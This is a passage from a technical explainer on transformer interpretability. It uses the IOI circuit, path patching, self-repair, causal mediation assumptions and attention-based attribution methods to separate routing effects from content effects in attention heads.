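| Duplicate Token Heads (0, 3) | the second "John" | the first "John" | values of the S-Inhibition Heads |
| Induction Heads (5, 6) | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" | values of the S-Inhibition Heads |
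| S-Inhibition Heads (7, 8) | the final "to" | the second "John" | queries of the Name Mover Heads |
| Name Mover Heads (9, 10) | the final "to" | "Mary" | the logits |

The two remaining groups also act at the final "to". Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup Name Mover Heads contribute little until the ordinary Name Movers stop working.

The Name Movers copy almost any name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's residual stream through a Name Mover's OV circuit, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The S-Inhibition Heads determine which name the Name Movers attend to. Replacing their contribution to the Name Movers' queries with its value from the baseline prompt moved the Name Movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

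The S-Inhibition Heads send two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Reversing only the identity signal reduced it to 1.77, and reversing only the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. The results roughly fit the formula 2.31p + 0.99t, where p and t are 1 for an intact position or identity signal, respectively, and −1 for a reversed one. The heads therefore mostly send position information, which moves through the network as content before it affects routing.

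### Is the repeated name content or routing?

Suppose we change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". For a similar pair of sentences in the TransformerLens tutorial, this edit moves the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" from 3.3 to −3.2. Whether this effect of about 6.5 counts as routing or content depends on which heads we examine.

The edit changes routing at the Duplicate Token Heads. The second name supplies their query, so they attend back to the earlier occurrence of whichever name it is, "John" or "Mary". The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second name in both sentences, but the edit changes the content stored there. At the Name Movers, the edit changes routing again, because their queries change and attention moves from one name to the other. The content at the two names in the first clause is the same in both sentences because the edit comes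 after them.

We can remove the ambiguity by classifying whole paths from an input token to the output. A path counts as content only if it enters every head on the way through the value, and as routing if it enters at least one head through a query or a key. By this rule, the main influence of the second "John" is routing, although it passes through two layers of heads as content. A path that counts as routing overall can therefore still count as content at a single head.

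Larger models show a similar division by depth. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on tasks in which a request, such as a question about a story, selects one item from a context. They ran a model on one prompt and replaced the residual stream at its last token, in a middle layer, with that from a second prompt. The model then answered the second prompt's request using the first prompt's context. If the second prompt asks for the city and the first prompt's story takes place in Paris, the model answers "Paris". In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the correct answer kept more than 70 percent of its original probability after an intervention that enforced this division. Researchers can therefore move the request between prompts in the middle layers, and it determines what the model retrieves in the late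 layers. The intervention replaces the input to queries, keys and values together, so it doesn't prove that the request acts only through queries.

### Path patching

To measure influence along a path, we need path-specific effects. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

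G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Giving each appearance its own label turns the network into a function of four inputs,

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

With all four set to x, this is the original network. To measure the effect through f₀ and then f₁, we set x₃ to the new input x′ and leave the others at x. The output changes by f₁(f₀(x′) + x) − f₁(f₀(x) + x). The computation uses f₀ twice, once with each input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that this construction is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect, in which the chosen paths carry the new input and all others carry the old one.

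In a transformer, a path can enter a head through its query, key or value, so each pair of heads has three separate edges between them. Wang and colleagues measure the effect of one edge at a time, such as the edge from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover's query.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the model on the baseline prompt and save the S-Inhibition Head's output.
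3. Run the clean prompt again with the S-Inhibition Head's output replaced by its baseline value and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. Record the query that the Name Mover would now compute.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the Name Mover's query with the recorded one. Let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every path that passes through a third head. The feed-forward networks still respond, so an effect that Wang and colleagues call direct may pass through them. Recording the key or the value in step 3 instead of the query tests the other two edges. Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the logits. For the S-Inhibition Heads, they found that values mattered most, that some earlier heads also had an effect through the keys, and that queries had no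 significant effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths and tested the usual account of induction heads in a small two-layer model. For every path the account treats as unimportant, they replaced the input with one from an unrelated text, then checked how well the model still predicted the next token. On their scale, 100 percent means no change on any token, and 0 percent means the account does no better than ignoring the induction heads.

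| What the induction heads' inputs may depend on | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Value: only the token at the attended position | 64.1% |
| Query: only the current token | 48.7% |
| Key: only the output of the previous-token head | 53.3% |
| All three restrictions together | 28.2% |

Each restriction leaves the head's other two inputs intact, which is why the score under any single restriction is higher than the score under all three. Separately, the restrictions lower the score by 36, 51 and 47 percentage points, a total of 134, but together they lower it by only 72. Some overlap is to be expected, because damaging the value lowers the score less when the head already attends to the wrong place.

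The value was easier to describe than the routing. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also allowed first-layer heads to pass on information about the attended token, the share explained by the value account rose to 86.2 percent. The routing account needed more changes because the heads match several recent tokens rather than one, and one of the two heads also attends to tokens that often repeat, whether or not the preceding text matches. With these paths included, the joint account explained 73.5 percent.

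A high score shows that a set of paths is sufficient, but not that it is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that if a model decides by a majority vote of identical components, any set that contains a majority gets a perfect score, however many components it leaves out.

### A third factor and eight runs

Path patching treats the rest of the network as background. For the effect of a single head, this background, which we can call the bypass, is everything that reaches the output without passing through the head. It is a third factor beside routing and content. The four runs of the two-by-two decomposition hold the bypass fixed, so their result may depend on whether it comes from the baseline prompt or the clean prompt. Varying all three factors takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs. Two are ordinary runs on the two prompts. In each of the other six, the researcher runs one prompt and replaces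 the head's attention pattern, its values, or both with those from the other prompt.

In the earlier example, the four-position head's attention on the source rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while the source's value rises from 1 to 3. Suppose this head's output now reaches the logits only through a later head, which attends to it with weight 0.25 in the baseline prompt and 0.75 in the clean one. Other parts of the prompt set this later weight, so it belongs to the bypass. The final output is the product of the later weight, the attention and the value.

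| Routing | Content | Baseline bypass (0.25) | Clean bypass (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0.2) | Baseline (1) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Baseline (0.2) | Clean (3) | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Clean (0.8) | Baseline (1) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Clean (0.8) | Clean (3) | 0.60 | 1.80 |

With the baseline bypass, the pure routing effect is 0.15, the pure content effect is 0.10 and their interaction is 0.30. With the clean bypass, all three are three times as large, at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.90. Both sets are correct, but a study with only four runs would report just one of them.

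All eight runs together divide the total effect of 1.75 into seven parts:

- Each factor alone: routing 0.15, content 0.10, bypass 0.10
- Each pair: routing and content 0.30, routing and bypass 0.30, content and bypass 0.20
- All three together: 0.60

The last part, 0.90 − 0.30, is how much the interaction between routing and content grows when the bypass becomes clean. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for any number of heads removed together. A complete design with n factors needs 2ⁿ runs, so the 26 heads of the IOI circuit would need about 67 million runs even if each head were a single factor.

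In this example, the ratio of routing to content stays the same because the later head multiplies everything by one number. If the later head also changed its attention in response to what it received, the ratio could change. If later layers only added the head's output to the logits with a fixed weight, the interactions with the bypass would be zero, and four runs would be enough to separate routing from content.

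### How many patterns to freeze

A researcher who wants to remove routing has to choose how much of the network to freeze. Suppose we again change the second "John" to "Mary", but hold some attention patterns at their values from the original sentence.

| Frozen patterns | Routing that can still change |
|---|---|
| One Name Mover in layer 9 | every other head, including the other two Name Movers |
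| All heads in layer 9 | all heads in the other 11 layers, including the Name Mover in layer 10 |
| All 144 heads | none |

Freezing one head's attention pattern fixes where that head reads from, but earlier routing can still affect what it copies. If we freeze an S-Inhibition Head's pattern, the head continues to read from the second name, but the information there still depends on where the Duplicate Token Heads attended. An apparent content effect at one head can therefore result from routing a few layers earlier.

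Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so freezing one can't alter another's pattern. Freezing the whole layer removes the routing influence of all its heads at once, which matters when several heads do the same job, but heads in later layers can still attend differently. In the IOI sentence, freezing the layer that contains two of the three Name Movers would keep those two copying "Mary", but the third, in layer 10, could still switch to "John".

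Freezing every attention pattern leaves only the paths that count as content by the rule above. All the Name Movers then continue to attend to the first "Mary", where the content is unchanged, so almost the whole effect of the edit should disappear if Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit is right. The small effect that remains would be the correct content effect for the network, but a poor measure of how much the second "John" matters.

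Elhage and colleagues extend their frozen-attention experiment to isolate value composition by running the model repeatedly with the recorded patterns. In the first run, they save each head's output but add nothing to the residual stream. In each later run, they add the outputs saved in the previous run. The first run therefore includes only paths through no heads, the second adds paths through one head, and the third adds paths through two. The change in the model's loss between runs measures how much each length of path contributes. In their two-layer model, paths through two heads added little. They stress that this result concerns only value composition, and that query and key composition may still be important, as they are for the induction heads.

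### Later heads that re-attend

A change to one head can also cause later heads to compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers by replacing their outputs with averages over baseline prompts, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. The Backup Name Movers took over part of the work, and the Negative Name Movers pushed less strongly against the right answer. Researchers call this self-repair. A simple formula measures it, which *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applies to one of the Name Movers:

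change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair.

If a head directly contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5, self-repair is 1.5.

Part of this repair happens through routing. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair after the loss of the Name Movers to the two Negative Name Movers. When the model is already about to predict a token that appeared earlier, these heads attend to the earlier occurrence and reduce the token's logit. In an intact model, the Name Movers write "Mary" at the final position, and this output enters the negative heads' queries and directs their attention to "Mary". Without the Name Movers, the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less. The paper found that the backup heads work differently, but that the Name Movers influence their attention patterns too.

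Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated even in models trained without dropout. Self-repair also occurs outside the IOI task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text. Many heads in later layers showed it, although the repair was incomplete. Even some heads in the last layer did, where no attention or feed-forward layer follows and only the final rescaling of the residual stream remains. A head can therefore interact with its bypass even when no later head can re-attend.

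Gong and colleagues treat the backup heads as dormant components that become important only when the main ones fail. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, but removing the backups as well had 1.9 times the effect expected from summing the heads' individual effects. The logit difference also fell sharply when they removed the Name Movers while freezing the heads that their method identified as backups at their outputs from the intact model, so those heads' response to the removal must compensate for much of the loss. A fully dormant backup has no effect in the intact model, and Gong and colleagues prove that scores based only on each component's activation, gradient and individual removal can't always distinguish it from an irrelevant head.

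*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components already push against the earlier signal in the intact model, so removing the signal releases this push rather than switching on a backup. The paper tests this by varying the strength of the signal in steps instead of deleting it. A component that switches on should stay flat until the damage reaches some level, while one that always pushes back should respond in proportion. On a true-or-false task in four models, most of the tested components followed a straight line, which also predicted their responses at intermediate strengths left out of the fit. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the line, and all seven pushed against the signal. This is good evidence against a switch for those seven heads, though it leaves three unexplained. It also means that researchers can't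 avoid self-repair by making a smaller change, because the compensation only shrinks in proportion.

Self-repair affects measurements of routing as well as experiments that remove whole heads. If we patch a Name Mover's attention pattern so that it copies "John" instead of "Mary", the negative heads will tend to suppress "John" more and "Mary" less, which hides part of the routing effect. Freezing the outputs of all later heads lets us measure the effect without their response. Freezing only their attention patterns stops them from changing where they attend, but still lets them copy the changed information. Comparing these two runs with one in which no later heads are frozen shows how much of the compensation comes from routing.

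## What has to be assumed for the split to be meaningful

Every routing and content effect defined so far depends on at least one mixed output, such as the output of a head with its clean attention pattern and its baseline content. Often no prompt produces that mixture. Epidemiologists need strong assumptions to estimate the corresponding outcome for patients, but most of those assumptions are unnecessary for a transformer because a researcher can rerun it at will. The researcher still has to make several choices that determine what the result means.

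### Assumptions in studies of people

*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of medical studies, lists four conditions under which natural effects have a causal interpretation. For Pearl's example of the drug and the aspirin, they are:

1. No unmeasured factor affects both who takes the drug and who recovers.
2. No unmeasured factor affects both aspirin intake and recovery.
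3. No unmeasured factor affects both who takes the drug and how much aspirin they take.
4. Nothing that the drug itself changes affects both aspirin intake and recovery.

The total effect requires only the first condition, and a controlled direct effect requires only the first two. Assigning the drug at random ensures the first and third. It doesn't ensure the second, because patients still choose how much aspirin to take, and sicker patients may take more.

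The fourth condition stands in for a more abstract one, cross-world independence. In the notation used earlier, it requires Y(1, m) to be independent of M(0) for every m. Across patients, in other words, the outcome with the drug and a given dose of aspirin must be unrelated to the aspirin that the same patient would have taken without the drug. If all the conditions hold, researchers can compute the average of the unobservable outcome from ordinary data:

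average of Y(1, M(0)) = Σₘ (average outcome with the drug and aspirin m) × (proportion taking aspirin m without the drug).

Andrews and Didelez (2020) show in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that the fourth condition and cross-world independence can differ, though the review treats them as the same. They imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by letting people walk faster. An unobserved genetic marker slows people who still have their natural knees but has no effect on an artificial joint. The marker also worsens scarring after surgery, which lowers quality of life. Neither group shows confounding, because the marker doesn't affect walking speed in the surgery group and nobody in the other group has a surgical scar. But a patient's walking speed without surgery still predicts their quality of life with it,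 so cross-world independence fails.

Andrews and Didelez simulated this situation with 327,680 combinations of parameters. In the worst plausible case for a yes-or-no outcome, the true natural direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, an error of almost 70 percent. Without the independence assumption, the same data would fit any effect between −0.42 and 0.57.

### The residual stream as a recanting witness

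Inside a transformer, the fourth condition fails for almost every head. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) works out which path-specific effects researchers can recover from ordinary experiments when no hidden factor affects two variables at once. One of its examples is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly, and it also leads patients to take antibiotics, which also affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. We would then have to give pneumonia its value with AZT on the direct path to survival, and its value without AZT on the path through antibiotics.

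Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because it gives one story along one path and a different story along another. A variable other than the treatment is a recanting witness if three paths exist:

- a path from the treatment to the variable that belongs to the effect under study
- a path from the variable to the outcome that also belongs to it
- another path from the variable to the outcome that doesn't.

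Avin and colleagues prove that experiments can't recover the effect in this case by constructing two models that give the same results in every experiment. We can picture them as two populations in which two thirds of people are ill without treatment and one third are ill with it. In the first population, treatment cures everyone who would have been ill and makes everyone else ill. In the second, it cures one third, while another third are ill either way and the rest are well either way. No trial can distinguish the populations, because each person is either treated or untreated. But the path-specific effect depends on how each person's outcome with treatment relates to their outcome without it, and this differs between the populations.

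For an attention head, the residual stream at a position it reads from has the same causal role as pneumonia. The prompt determines the vector xₚ at that position, and xₚ affects the output through both the key and the value. The pure routing effect requires xₚ to have its clean value on the path through the key and its baseline value on the path through the value, so xₚ is a recanting witness. The only exception is the first layer, where xₚ is the embedding of the input and so counts as the treatment, which the definition of a recanting witness excludes.

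Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the same structure occurs on a larger scale. The residual stream carries information around every component as well as into it, so any component a researcher patches has a recanting witness upstream.

Patching the residual stream changes keys and values together, so it can't separate routing from content. The patch has to come after the key and value paths divide.

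### What rerunning a network removes

In a transformer, a researcher can make that patch, and most of the other obstacles disappear too.

| Obstacle in studies of people | Situation in a transformer |
|---|---|
| Hidden common causes | The researcher chooses both prompts and can record every activation |
| Each patient experiences only one treatment | The same network processes both prompts |
| The first treatment may affect the response to the second | A run leaves the weights as they were |
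| A recanting witness | The researcher can patch keys and values separately |

According to Andrews and Didelez, checking cross-world independence in people would require a "crossover trial without carryover effects", which is rarely possible. Two runs of a network are such a trial. Patching also produces the mixed output directly, so the researcher doesn't need to assume independence.

Some critics of natural effects object that no well-defined intervention on a patient produces Y(1, M(0)). Andrews and Didelez describe one response, called separable effects. It assumes that the treatment has two components, one acting only through the mediator and one acting only in other ways, and that doctors could in principle give either without the other. In medicine, researchers have to find such components or at least argue that they could exist. In an attention head, the connections into the queries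 and keys are one component and the connection into the values is the other, and path patching sets them separately. A mixed output therefore results from an ordinary intervention on the network.

Natural effects also take no more compute than controlled ones. To measure a head's pure content effect with the rest of the network at baseline, a researcher runs the clean prompt to save the values, then runs the baseline prompt twice, the second time with the clean values in place. A controlled effect with uniform attention takes the same three runs, with the uniform pattern imposed in the last two.

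Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more sceptical about what patching can establish. They argue that it supports claims about how an edit changes a measure of behaviour over a set of prompts, but that claims about what the model would have done on the same prompt under an unobserved intervention are largely unverifiable. However, a mixed output comes from an intervention that the researcher does carry out, and Joshi and colleagues accept that such a result can hold for a particular forward pass. Their objection applies more strongly to the broader conclusions that researchers often draw from that result. If a head's clean pattern raises the logit difference by 0.6 on one prompt, it doesn't follow that the head's function is to find the person named in the question, or that it will behave the same way on other prompts.

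### Telling controlled effects from natural ones

Natural and controlled effects are equally easy to compute, so the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to know. A natural effect describes what a change in content does when attention is set to what one of the two prompts produces, while a controlled effect describes what the change does at an attention level the researcher has chosen.

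On a single pair of prompts, the same number can be both a pure or total content effect and a controlled direct effect. This follows from the consistency rule for potential outcomes in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, an article on identifying these effects: Y(a, M(a′)) equals Y(a, m) whenever M(a′) equals m. For given content, an attention pattern therefore produces the same output wherever the researcher got it. In the four-position head from earlier, the source's attention is 0.2 in the baseline prompt and 0.8 in the clean one. Changing the content with attention frozen at 0.2 gives 0.4, which is both the pure content effect and the controlled direct effect at 0.2. Freezing attention at 0.8 instead gives 1.6, which is both the total content effect and the controlled direct effect at 0.8.

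The two kinds of effect differ if neither prompt produces the frozen level. The 0.5 that the uniform pattern gave for this head is therefore only a controlled effect. Averages over many prompts raise the same issue. In the IOI experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced activations with their means over baseline prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that no input produces such a mean, so it defines neither a pure indirect effect nor an interaction in their sense.

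They also separate when a researcher averages effects over several pairs of prompts while holding attention at one common level. The table shows two pairs. The common level is 0.4, the average of their baseline attention.

| | Baseline attention | Change in value | Effect at the pair's own baseline attention | Effect at attention 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Pair 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
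| Average | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The average pure content effect is 0.35 and the average controlled effect is 0.5. For a linear readout and a single source position, the relation between them is

average pure content effect = average attention × average change in value + covariance of the two.

Here the covariance is −0.15, because the head attends less to the source in the pair where the source's value changes more. If attention and the change in value were independent across prompts, the covariance would be zero and the two averages would agree. This is the network's version of cross-world independence, and a researcher can measure it instead of having to assume it.

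Whether the average is a natural or a controlled effect therefore depends on where the frozen pattern comes from. It is a natural effect if every pair uses a pattern that one of its own two prompts produces. It is a controlled effect if all pairs share one pattern, or if the pattern comes from outside the pair.

Epidemiologists also use an intermediate kind, the interventional effect, which gives each person a mediator value drawn at random from a group. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) reports that interventional direct effects can be read as a weighted average of controlled direct effects. If we draw the attention for each pair at random from 0.2 and 0.6, the average content effect is again 0.5, because the draw breaks the link between a prompt's attention and its values. Interventional effects avoid cross-world assumptions in medicine,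 but Andrews and Didelez warn that the direct and indirect parts may not add up to the total effect. For a network, there is little reason to accept that drawback unless the question is about a random attention pattern.

Some papers use "controlled" and "natural" differently. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of gender bias, measures the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) and calls it a controlled effect because the experiment forces an activation to change. It reserves "natural" for estimates from observational methods. By the definitions here, its measure is a total indirect effect, and therefore natural, because each input's own counterpart produces M(0). Every patch forces an activation to change, so that can't distinguish controlled effects from natural ones.

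The word "pinned" can mislead in the same way. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) pin components downstream of the ones they patch, so that the downstream components cannot compensate. They pin each component at its value on the prompt the run starts from, so the effect is still of the natural type. But what they hold fixed matters a great deal. Without pinning, patching the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit had a larger effect than patching the Name Movers (0.74 compared with 0.14). With pinning, averaged over many choices of what to pin, it had a smaller effect (0.60 compared with 1.16).

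An average can also hide large differences between prompts. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured the pure indirect effect of each head in the IOI circuit on 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation across pairs was larger than the size of the mean. One Name Mover had a mean effect of 0.82 with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±0.065, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.05. Its mean is therefore estimated precisely but poorly predicts the head's effect on any one prompt.

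### Choosing the baseline and the mediator

For natural effects, the baseline prompt also sets the level at which the other factor is held when measuring a pure effect, and the choice of baseline can change which heads rank as most important. Some of these choices matter less when the edit is small. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and its bypass is at most the product of how far the edit moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and the greatest curvature of the later computation. When both distances are small, the pure and total effects are nearly equal. But a small edit also narrows the question, since it can't show what a mechanism does if it leaves that mechanism unchanged.

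The researcher also has to choose a mediator. Mueller and colleagues organise their survey by type of mediator because each type has advantages and drawbacks. For routing, the researcher can patch the attention pattern, the scores before the softmax, or the queries and keys.

Patching all of a position's scores has the same effect as patching its whole attention pattern, because the softmax turns the same scores into the same weights. The results differ if the researcher patches the entry for only one attended position. In the earlier case, "Rome" and "Paris" both have a score of 2.2 and each gets half the attention. Lowering the score of "Paris" to 0 changes the weights to 0.9 for "Rome" and 0.1 for "Paris". Lowering the weight on "Paris" directly from 0.5 to 0.1 leaves "Rome" at 0.5, so the weights sum to only 0.6, which can't happen in an ordinary run.

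Patching queries and keys separately shows whether a routing effect comes from the queries or the keys. But the attention score is a product of the two, so they interact. If the query and key were single numbers that rose from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 3, their product would rise by 5, from 1 to 6. Changing the query alone would add 1 and changing the key alone would add 2, so the remaining 2 would come from their interaction, even before the softmax.

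The direct effect includes everything the mediator leaves out. If a researcher patches only the queries, any effect of the keys counts as direct, so it would be wrong to call the direct effect a content effect. The whole attention pattern is therefore the safest mediator for separating routing from content. The routing part can then be divided further into queries and keys.

An attention pattern has one weight for each position, so transferring it between prompts of different lengths requires an extra rule. Suppose "Rome" has a weight of 0.9 in the clean prompt, and the baseline replaces it with "New York", which is two tokens. The researcher could put the whole 0.9 on "York", split it evenly, or divide it in the baseline run's proportions. The head may have stored the useful information at only one of the two tokens, so the choice of rule can change the result. Each rule also creates a pattern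 that neither prompt produced, so the result is a controlled effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues avoid the problem in their IOI experiments by using the same sentence template for both prompts and changing only the names.

### Combinations that no prompt produces

Even with matching prompts, a mixed output can put the network in a state that it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost one gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that, for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates, some such mixture falls outside.

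Attention patterns and values can arguably be mixed safely only if every pattern can occur with every set of values. A trained head usually won't meet this condition, because how much it attends to a position depends on what that position contains. A mixed output is still a weighted average of values from one prompt, which limits how strange it can be, but later layers may never have received such an output from that head. For example, a uniform pattern may make a head that normally copies one name write a blend of every token in the sentence.

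Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from natural activations matters depends on the claim. It is harmless to many claims if later layers don't respond to it, but more serious if it activates what they call a hidden pathway. They illustrate this with a small network in which one hidden unit is inactive for all natural inputs. A common kind of patch, adding the average difference between two classes, switched the network's decision as intended, but for one of the two inputs only by activating that unit. When they moved the patched activation back into the natural range, the decision no longer switched. The original result looked like evidence for the network's normal mechanism, but the patch had worked through a different one.

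They also show that a patch can appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another. They recommend that researchers report how far patched activations depart from natural ones and test the same patch in several contexts. In one set of synthetic tests, a training method that keeps patched activations close to natural ones reduced a measure of this departure from 0.032 to 0.007 without losing accuracy. But they caution that a smaller departure doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

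Hidden pathways matter little for a head's direct contribution to the logits, because it passes only through the final rescaling. They are a greater risk for effects that pass through later layers, where an unusual input can change attention or activate feed-forward units.

Sometimes a researcher can check a mixture against a real prompt. For the clean prompt "Anna lives in Paris. Boris lives in Rome. Boris lives in" and the baseline "Anna lives in Paris. Boris lives in Oslo. Anna lives in", combining clean routing with baseline content should make the head copy "Oslo". The prompt "Anna lives in Paris. Boris lives in Oslo. Boris lives in" should do the same without patching, so the researcher can compare the head's output in the two cases. This works because different tokens control the routing and the content. When one token supplies both the key and the value, as "keep" did in the small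 models that Elhage and colleagues studied, there may be no real prompt to compare with.

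## Attribution methods that hold attention fixed

Many attribution methods use only a single run of the model on the clean prompt. Some score tokens by the attention weights in that run alone, which leaves out the content the heads copy. Others trace that content while holding the weights constant, so the result does not account for whatever caused the routing.

### Attention weights as explanations

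Attention weights show only how much a head reads from each position. The model already computes them, and they look like shares of importance because each head's weights sum to one. But a position with weight 0.8 adds nothing to the head's output if the value there is zero. The weights also describe routing incompletely, because they show where a head attends but not which tokens, such as "she" in the earlier example, made it attend there.

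The best-known dispute over attention weights dates from 2019. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Jain and Wallace found that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that it was often possible to change them without changing the output much. In the same year, Serrano and Smith found that a weight helps predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predict this effect better.

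One possible explanation for Jain and Wallace's second finding is that moving attention between positions with equal values doesn't change a head's output. The finding is therefore good evidence against using an attention weight as a measure of effect, but it doesn't show that routing is unimportant when the values differ.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the attention weights but learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), scores a source s, which may be a token or a whole sentence of the prompt, by

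score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s).

Here h runs over every head in every layer, and aₕ(s) is head h's attention to the source while the model generates its answer. The coefficient θₕ is the same for all prompts, and training sets it as follows.

1. Take 2,000 example prompts with the model's answers. For each one, hide a random half of the tokens from every head, and repeat this 32 times with different tokens.
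2. Record the probability of the original answer each time.
3. Choose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer.

Training takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but it is done only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summarisation and question answering with two models. They also used it to trace a third model's answers to its intermediate reasoning. They measured how far the log-probability of an answer fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat both gradients and a plain average of attention over heads. It did about as well as a separate linear model fitted to many removals for each answer. This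 held even for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model on which the plain average did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself.

These results renew the case for attention weights as predictors, but not as explanations of routing. Each head's coefficient stands in for the value of what the head reads, as if that value were the same at every position. AT2 is trained on removals that let the model redistribute its attention, so it predicts the total effect of removing a token. It can therefore give a steering token a high score if the heads that attend to such tokens have large coefficients. But the score doesn't show whether the token acted through routing or content.

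### Weighting attention by content

A more direct way to include content is to multiply each attention weight by what the head copies. Through one head, position j sends position i the vector Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ, whose length is a simple measure of how much j sends. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) attributes this measure to a 2020 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues, who found that for frequent tokens, high attention weights tend to go with short value vectors. A head can therefore attend strongly to a frequent token and copy very little from it.

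*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends the measure to the whole attention layer. For each position, it divides the length of the contribution from other positions by the sum of that length and the length of the position's own contribution. Attention rollout, an earlier method that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, assumes a ratio of about 0.5. The ratio was considerably lower in the models tested, so rollout exaggerates how much information moves between positions.

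However, a length has no sign. In the head that reads from Anna and Boris, values of +1 and −1 have the same length but push the output in opposite directions. To explain a particular prediction, we need the signed value cₚ from the two-by-two decomposition.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces value zeroing, which measures the effect of a token's content. To find how much position i depends on token j in a given layer, the method sets j's value vector to zero in every head of that layer, leaves all queries and keys unchanged, and compares the layer's new output at position i with the original. The paper argues against removing the token's whole vector because that would change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention pattern being studied.

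The paper tests the method on BERT, a model that fills in missing words and whose heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. In "Sara noticed ___ white hospitals", the word "hospitals" determines whether the gap should be "these" or "this". BERT chose correctly in 96 percent of such sentences, so it must use that word. Yet raw attention weights gave the word less credit than random scores did. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors improved the result considerably, and value zeroing gave the word the most credit. The task suits a content measure because the model presumably has to copy the noun's number (singular or plural) to the gap. But the task wouldn't reveal a method's failure to credit words that only affect where heads attend.

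### Compared with zero or with a baseline

All these content measures hold routing at its factual level, which means the attention pattern that the clean prompt produced. They can still differ in what they compare the value with. For a head with a linear readout, a position's score is one of these:

- Against zero: Aₚ(1) × cₚ(1)
- Against the baseline prompt: Aₚ(1) × [cₚ(1) − cₚ(0)]

Scores against the baseline add up to the total content effect, while scores against zero add up to the output and so don't measure the change between two prompts. In the four-position head, the source scores 1.6 against the baseline and 2.4 against zero, but replacing the whole baseline prompt with the clean one changes the output by only 2.2. The score against zero exceeds this total effect because it includes the 0.2 that the source already contributed in the baseline prompt.

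Subtracting the two prompts' zero-baseline scores doesn't isolate content either. For the source, the difference is 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2, which is the whole effect, including routing, because each score holds attention fixed at a different weight, 0.8 for one prompt and 0.2 for the other. A researcher who sees a contribution grow between frozen-attention analyses of two prompts therefore has to check whether the weight, the value, or both grew.

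### Following content through the network

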